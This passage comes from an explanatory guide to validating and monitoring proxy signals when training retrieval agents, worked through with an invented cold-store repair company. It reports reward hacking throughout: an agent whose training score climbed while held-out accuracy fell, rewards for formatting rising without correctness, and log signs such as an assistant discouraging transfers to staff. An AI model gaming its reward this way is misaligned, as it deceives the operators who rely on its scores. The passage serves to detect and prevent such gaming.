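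The 95% agreement is less impressive than it looks. Zhang and colleagues report that about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so an index that always reported no clear effect would have agreed with most of them. They also report that about 86.5% of their index's results were not significant. With shares that far apart, agreement could be at most about 92.5%, so at least one of these figures must be off. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used to predict it, which makes agreement more likely.

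The index may still be worth using. It finds 65% of the good changes, so Netflix would need about 53% more tests to get the same benefit, but shorter tests could allow up to four times as many. In another application, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that after the first month, index-based estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. A policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo.

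*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. Most of them thought that short-term gains rarely become long-term losses, but they named changes to signals of content quality or relevance as one exception, which gives retrieval teams particular reason for caution. For instance, when Facebook stopped using several quality signals in its ranking for a random group of users, activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. The participants concluded that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments.

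### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

A company with records of many past experiments can use them to choose between proxies. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a new test and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

quality = ρ / √(1 + e/v).

Here ρ is the correlation between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the outcome, v is how much the true effects on the proxy vary between experiments, and e is the error variance in the new test.

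The best proxy depends on the size of the test, because e shrinks as the test grows. Suppose that in a small test, proxy 1 has ρ = 0.9 and e/v = 8, while proxy 2 has ρ = 0.6 and e/v = 0.5. Their qualities are 0.30 and 0.49, so proxy 2 is better despite its lower ρ. With 20 times as many users, the qualities become 0.76 and 0.59, and proxy 1 is better. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) extends the idea by giving the true outcome a weight that depends on the size of the experiment and the quality of the proxy.

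Estimating ρ from past results is difficult because the proxy and the outcome share noise. If chance gives one group easier tickets, that group will have both more closed tickets and more repairs, even when the two retrievers are identical. In simulated experiments by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, but the added noise raises the correlation between the measured effects to about 0.53. They use a statistical model to remove the shared noise. Another remedy, which Sigerson and colleagues describe, is to split each experiment's users at random, then measure the proxy in one half and the outcome in the other.

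On 307 past tests of a recommender, Tripuraneni and colleagues' method combined three proxies into one with a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier way of combining them and 0.258 for the best single proxy. Even 0.302 is modest. By their formula, which assumes normally distributed effects centred on zero, a proxy of that quality points in the right direction about 60% of the time. That figure includes tests with tiny effects, so the proxy should do better when the measured effect is large.

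The method assumes new experiments resemble the old ones. A proxy learned from changes to notifications may not work for changes to ranking, and Goodhart's law applies once a team targets the proxy. One workshop participant gave Sigerson and colleagues the example of a team that finds seven-day activity predicts 60-day activity and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. The cold-store company probably has only a handful of past comparisons to learn from, so it would do better to run a few long ones and use a single signal it understands.

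### Stress tests

An operator can also change the system or its answers in a known way and check how the signal responds.

| Change | What the signal should do |
|---|---|
| Replace the most useful passages with others on the same topic | Fall |
| Give a polite answer with no content | Fall to near its minimum |
| Correct a wrong diagnosis, keeping the style | Rise |
| Add genuine citations that don't support the answer | Not rise |
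| Swap the order of two answers, or change only the layout | Stay the same |

Bing ran a test of the first kind by deliberately making its search results worse. According to Sigerson and colleagues, users spent more effort rewording their queries and gradually came back less often. A short test that counted queries would have scored the worse results as better, as happened with Bing's earlier bug. The cold-store company should run this kind of test on old tickets or test controllers rather than on customers' food.

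*Judging the Judges* (2024) found that dummy answers such as "Yes" and "Sure" easily fooled some model judges, though those models are now old. It also found that judges caught completely wrong answers more easily than partly wrong ones. A test set should therefore include plausible answers that are only partly wrong, such as the advice to lengthen the watchdog timer, which is correct about everything except the cause.

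For citations, the company could take 100 answers with known results and give each one two extra citations to real manual pages that are irrelevant to the diagnosis. If the average score rises, the signal is rewarding the number of citations.

A test of whether a judge's verdict changes with the form of the input should also repeat identical input, because some judges give different verdicts even then. In Han and Kim's experiment, swapping the order of the two answers gave an inconsistent result in 11% to 22% of comparisons, depending on the judge. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was inconsistent in 14%, but its combined verdict from both orders never changed when they repeated the whole procedure, so its inconsistency must come almost entirely from the order. Judging each pair in both orders and counting a contradiction as a tie, as they did, limits the effect of order on the verdicts.

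A judge that gave every answer the same score would pass the citation and order tests, so the operator also needs tests where the score should change. A judge that passes all of these tests could still have faults the operator didn't test for.

### Combining human and model judgements

Human audits are expensive, so an operator may want to add thousands of cheap verdicts from a model judge. If the judge accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, and the true success rate is p, it will report a rate of

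q = t·p + f·(1 − p), which gives p = (q − f) / (t − f).

The operator can estimate t and f from cases that both people and the judge have labelled.

von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, build this correction into a Bayesian model, which yields a range of plausible values for each rate. They tested it on systems that retrieve five passages and then answer or decline, using benchmark answer keys in place of human audits. On questions that require facts from two articles, the judge, GPT-4o mini, gave these results:

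| Model that answered | Correct by the key | Correct by the judge | Wrong answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 30.4% | 57% | 43% |
| Gemma3 12B | 31.5% | 55% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32.9% | 52% | 32% |

The first column comes from the paper's main results for one retriever. The paper's table of judge errors gives 21% for all three models, which is inconsistent with the error rates beside it.

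The judge ranks the three models in the reverse of the answer key's order, because it accepts more wrong answers from the weaker ones. An operator therefore needs the judge's error rates for each version separately. Correcting Qwen's 52% with Apertus's error rates would give a success rate of about 20% instead of 33%. Some of the judge's apparent errors may be cases where it accepted a correct answer in different words, since the key accepted only exact matches.

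Extra verdicts from this judge barely improved the estimate of Apertus's success rate. With 200 labelled cases, the 95% range was 12.5 points wide. Adding 5,000 judge verdicts narrowed it only to 11.5 points and left the average error at 2.3 points. Von Däniken and colleagues attribute the small gain to the judge's many false positives. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, 5,000 verdicts would narrow the range to about six points, so much of the remaining uncertainty apparently comes from estimating those rates from only 200 cases. Reducing that uncertainty would take more human labels rather than more judge verdicts.

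The model also separates correct answers from appropriate behaviour, which von Däniken and colleagues define as answering correctly when retrieval found the necessary passages and declining when it didn't. This definition is strict, since it counts a correct answer from memory as a failure. On one set of real Google queries, three language models using the same retriever answered 23.9% to 24.3% of questions correctly. But Apertus behaved appropriately in only 16.4% of cases, compared with 41.4% for Gemma3 and 49.6% for Qwen3.5, mainly because it almost never declined. An operator whose users act on wrong answers would therefore prefer Qwen3.5, even though the three success rates are nearly equal.

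Which labels to collect also depends on what the operator wants to estimate. For appropriate behaviour, labelling only whether retrieval succeeded gave 58% to 66% as much information as labelling both retrieval and answers, while labelling only the answers gave 29% to 41%. Retrieval labels were almost useless for estimating the success rate. Labelling both was never much worse than the best alternative, so it is a sensible default for an operator who hasn't yet decided how to use the audit.

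## Optimising within limits and detecting divergence

Suppose the closing rate passes its audit and the cold-store company starts training its retriever on closed tickets. The audit covered only the retrievers that existed at the time. Training produces new ones, which may close more tickets in ways no audited version did. The company therefore needs limits on the training and a way to detect when closed tickets no longer correspond to lasting repairs.

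### A measure kept out of training

One safeguard is a second measure that is not used in training. The company could train on closed tickets and check the restarts that its controllers record. Counting closed tickets among new customers wouldn't work as the second measure, because those tickets have the same flaws as the ones in the training data.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, describes a problem that was caught with such a measure. A search agent earned points for matching the correct answer and for using words from the passages it retrieved, and lost points for extra tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls. By step 1,000 the training score had climbed to about 0.50, but accuracy on questions kept out of training had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%, and the agent was searching only about once per question. The training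 score alone would have looked like steady progress. This is one run of a small model, so the exact timing means little.

A held-out measure stops being independent once a team uses it to choose between versions. If the company compares twenty retrievers on restarts and ships the best, restarts have become a target too. The company can set aside another group of tickets and use them only to check the final choice.

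### Minimum standards

A team can also refuse to release a version that falls below a set standard on other measures. The cold-store company might require that repeat contact does not rise and that audited repairs fall by no more than two percentage points.

Such rules are weaker than they look when audits are small. If the company audits 200 tickets per version and blocks a release only for a statistically significant fall, it will miss a real fall from 80% to 75% almost four times in five. A stricter rule would block a release unless the data ruled out any fall larger than two points. Adding more standards, however, blocks more harmless releases. With ten independent standards, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless releases would fail at least one. Standards also don't protect against harms that nobody thought to measure.

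### Adding signals or gating them

A team that trains on several signals at once has to combine them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual options: a weighted sum, a sum after putting the signals on a common scale, a strict order of priority, a main signal with limits on the others, or a set of systems that make different trade-offs.

The weakness of adding scores is that an answer with a wrong diagnosis still earns credit for citations and brevity. The table below gives invented scores for three answers about the nightly restarts. Its last column uses correct × (1 + citations + brevity), which gives that credit only if the diagnosis is correct.

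| Answer | Correct | Citations | Brevity | Added | Multiplied | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, thinly cited | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Wrong, well cited | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, no citations | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Adding a correctness score to a citation score can rank a wrong answer with citations above a right answer without them. Multiplying the scores prevents this but gives a right answer without citations the same zero as a wrong one. Gating, which counts the citation score only when the answer is correct, avoids both problems.

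In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyse why training finds this weakness. In one of their examples, an easy strategy always earns the side reward but gives a correct answer only 10% of the time. A careful strategy is correct 91% of the time and earns the side reward 10% of the time. When the two rewards are weighted equally, the easy strategy averages 1.10 and the careful one 1.01. They prove that, in an idealised version of training, the easy strategy takes over whatever the starting point.

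Halving the weight of the side reward helps in this example, where the careful strategy then leads by 0.96 to 0.60. But on a harder task, where the careful strategy is correct only 37% of the time, the easy strategy leads again, by 0.60 to 0.42. A weight that is safe on easy tickets may therefore be unsafe on hard ones. In experiments on mathematics and programming, Li and colleagues found that a lower weight delayed the loss of correctness but didn't prevent it, and that a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. Rescaling the signals or using constraints also reduced correctness.

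Gating worked much better than addition. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with a bonus for short answers solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts with gating and 22.0% with addition. The gated model's answers were still 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone.

The same pattern appears in retrieval. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports that when a medical search agent was given a small extra reward for correct formatting, that reward rose steadily while correctness fluctuated without improving. Both rose once formatting was rewarded only in correct answers. Verma also turned to gating, and CaRR's reward for search agents already gives rubric credit only to correct answers.

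A gated reward is only as reliable as the signal used for the gate. If the company uses closed tickets as the gate, the watchdog answer passes and also receives the citation bonus. A gated reward also gives the model little to learn from when nearly every answer is wrong.

### Several signals with one flaw

Combining signals gives less protection than their number suggests if they tend to be wrong on the same cases. For J signals whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent signals is

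J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. At that correlation, adding any number of judges could not make the panel equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent judges.

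A team also cannot detect an error that all its judges share by looking for disagreement. If every judge gives two extra points to answers that open confidently, the scores look exactly as they would if those answers were two points better. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for the general case and conclude that finding such an error requires outside evidence or further assumptions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that training on a panel with a shared bias leads to the system that suits the panel's biased average.

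Averaging still removes the errors that judges don't share. In one test on mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab found that five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge. No weighting scheme clearly beat a plain average. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal earlier found that panels of reward models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Panels whose members had separate initial training did better.

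For the cold-store company, closed tickets, few repeat contacts and few transfers to staff could all result from customers giving up. Adding the controllers' restart records would help more than adding another measure that depends on customers' persistence.

### Penalties for moving away from a trusted system

Training can also include a penalty that grows as the new system behaves less like a trusted one, such as the retriever now in service. The training procedure then maximises

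signal − β × distance,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β allows the system to exploit the signal, while a large one prevents real improvements and preserves the old retriever's mistakes. With heavy-tailed errors, the usual KL penalty also gives no guarantee, as Kwa and colleagues proved.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a penalty from how well the signal tracks the goal. They assume that, under the trusted system, the signal has a known correlation r with the true reward. Many possible true rewards fit that description, and their method trains for the least favourable one. With both rewards scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the trusted system, it maximises

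r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²).

Here m is the new system's average signal, and χ² measures how far its mix of situations and actions has moved from the trusted system's. If the assumptions hold, the true reward improves by at least this amount.

In the earlier audit example, the correlation between closed tickets and repairs was 0.53. If two new retrievers both raise the signal by half a standard deviation, their guaranteed improvement still depends on χ². If χ² is 0.29 for the first, its guaranteed improvement is 0.53 × 0.5 − 0.85 × 0.2, or about 0.10 standard deviations. If χ² is 0.5 for the second, the same calculation gives −0.16, so it could be worse than the trusted retriever.

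The researchers tested the method on simulated traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and tomato watering, and on a small chat model. None of the tests involved retrieval. They compared it with ORPO, the distance penalty proposed in *Correlated Proxies*. Higher is better throughout:

| Test | True reward, ORPO | True reward, robust method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
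| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin dosing | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato watering | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chat model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The robust method improved the worst case in every test but lowered the true reward in three of the five. It also took longer to train in most of the simulations, mainly because estimating the distance accurately takes more work. For insulin dosing, training time rose from about 7 hours to 37.

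The choice of r matters a lot. In the traffic test, Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and seven of them produced a system with a lower true reward than the trusted one. They picked a good value by its worst-case score, but they say there is no principled way to choose r. They suggest estimating it from a labelled sample, which an operator with an audit sample could do.

The guarantee doesn't cover actions the trusted system never takes. In retrieval, the trusted system would be the old retriever, which has never returned a manual written last week. A strict penalty could therefore keep new documents out of the results, even when they contain the right repair.

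### Stopping early

A team can also stop training when a held-out measure peaks, which in Verma's run would have meant keeping an agent from around step 500. This requires no estimate of distance, but chance can create a false peak. If twenty saved versions are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of two points, the highest-scoring one will score about 3.7 points above the average. The team should therefore measure its chosen version again on new cases.

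A short trial can also miss a later decline, as happened with DR Tulu's citation reward.

### Monitoring releases

These safeguards can all fail without anyone noticing, so the company also needs to compare the signal with the true outcome after each release:

1. Before the release, write down how many tickets to audit and what difference will trigger an investigation.
2. Leave a random tenth of tickets with the previous version, so that a new controller model or a hot summer affects both versions.
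3. Audit a fresh random sample from each version, including open tickets, once the 60 days are up.
4. Plot the closing rate and the audited repair rate side by side, with their margins of error.
5. If the closing rate rises and the repair rate doesn't, stop training on closed tickets, enlarge the audit and read cases where the two disagree.

The audit needs fresh cases because old ones gradually stop resembling current work, and engineers may learn which tickets the company checks. If the company changes the audit's questions or its model judge, it should rescore the previous version of the retriever under the new rules, so that a more lenient check isn't mistaken for a better retriever.

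Here are four invented releases, each with 10,000 tickets and an audit of 400:

| Release | Tickets closed | Audited repairs | Repair rate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 280 | 70.0% (65.5% to 74.5%) |
| 2 | 74% | 292 | 73.0% (68.6% to 77.4%) |
| 3 | 79% | 290 | 72.5% (68.1% to 76.9%) |
| 4 | 84% | 264 | 66.0% (61.4% to 70.6%) |

With 10,000 tickets, the closing rate has a margin of less than one point. The standard error of the difference between two audits is

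√(p₁(1 − p₁)/400 + p₂(1 − p₂)/400),

or about 3.2 points here, which gives a margin of roughly 6.3 points either way.

At release 2 the closing rate and the repair rate both rise, so there is no reason for alarm, although the audit alone can't confirm an improvement. At release 3 the closing rate rises by five points while the repair rate falls by half a point. This triggers an investigation but proves little, because the true change in the repair rate could be anything from −6.7 to +5.7 points. Auditing 1,600 tickets from each of releases 2 and 3 would halve the margin of error. If the measured change stayed near −0.5 points, the company could then rule out a five-point rise in the repair rate.

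The result for release 4 is clearer. Repairs fell by 6.5 points, with a range from −12.9 to −0.1, so closed tickets rose further without a similar rise in repairs. The company should go back to an earlier version. It still can't say that release 4 repairs fewer faults than release 1, because that four-point difference is within the margin of error.

These results arrive late. If the company releases a new version every month, it will ship release 5 before the audit of release 3 is complete. It could release less often, or watch for early signs while it waits.

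### Signs in the logs

A change in the logs can come from gaming or from a real improvement, so each sign needs a further check:

| Sign | Possible gaming | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter searches | The agent guesses early | The retriever finds the right document sooner | Audit the shortest runs |
| More citations per claim | The agent pads its answers | Recent faults need evidence from several manuals | Remove citations and see whether support is lost |
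| Fewer transfers to staff | The assistant hides or discourages the option | It solves more problems itself | Call customers who weren't transferred |
| More tickets closing just after a time limit | Silence counts as success | Engineers close old tickets in batches | Compare with controller records |
| The same passage in many results | The retriever favours text that wins clicks | One fault has become common | Compare with the number of reported faults |

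The investigation should also test explanations other than a flawed reward. When Verma's agent collapsed at step 1,302 with overlong outputs, the length limit seemed a likely cause. But the agent collapsed again at step 1,416 after the limit was doubled, which suggested that the reward was the cause.

Software can detect some of these signs. Shihab and colleagues built six detectors, including one that raises an alarm when the correlation between the proxy and the true reward drops by more than 0.5. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, 78.4% of the alarms were correct, and the detectors found 81.7% of the hacking cases. But calculating that correlation requires the true reward throughout a run, which is available in a simulator but not to a repair company. Shihab and colleagues also warn that normal behaviour changes over time and that agents can adapt to a detector. The company should therefore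 use its alarms to choose cases for people to read, and keep the alarms out of the training reward.

### When to retire a signal

The company can keep using a signal with a steady error rate if it corrects for the error. It should stop training on the signal when the error rate changes from version to version, as it did between releases 2 and 4, or when higher scores on the signal no longer come with better audit results. It should also reconsider a signal that has nearly reached its maximum. If 98% of tickets close, the remaining differences between retrievers may come mostly from errors in the signal.

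The company can retire the closing rate in stages. It would first stop training on closed tickets, then stop using them to choose between versions, and perhaps keep reporting them. Before relying on a replacement, such as two weeks without an unexplained restart, it should record and audit both signals for several releases.

Removing the signal from future training doesn't undo what the retriever has already learned. The company would have to restore a version from before the divergence and remove the training examples and stored notes that came from false closures. If closed tickets later track repairs again, that may only be because nobody is optimising for them any more, so the company should be slow to make them a target a second time.
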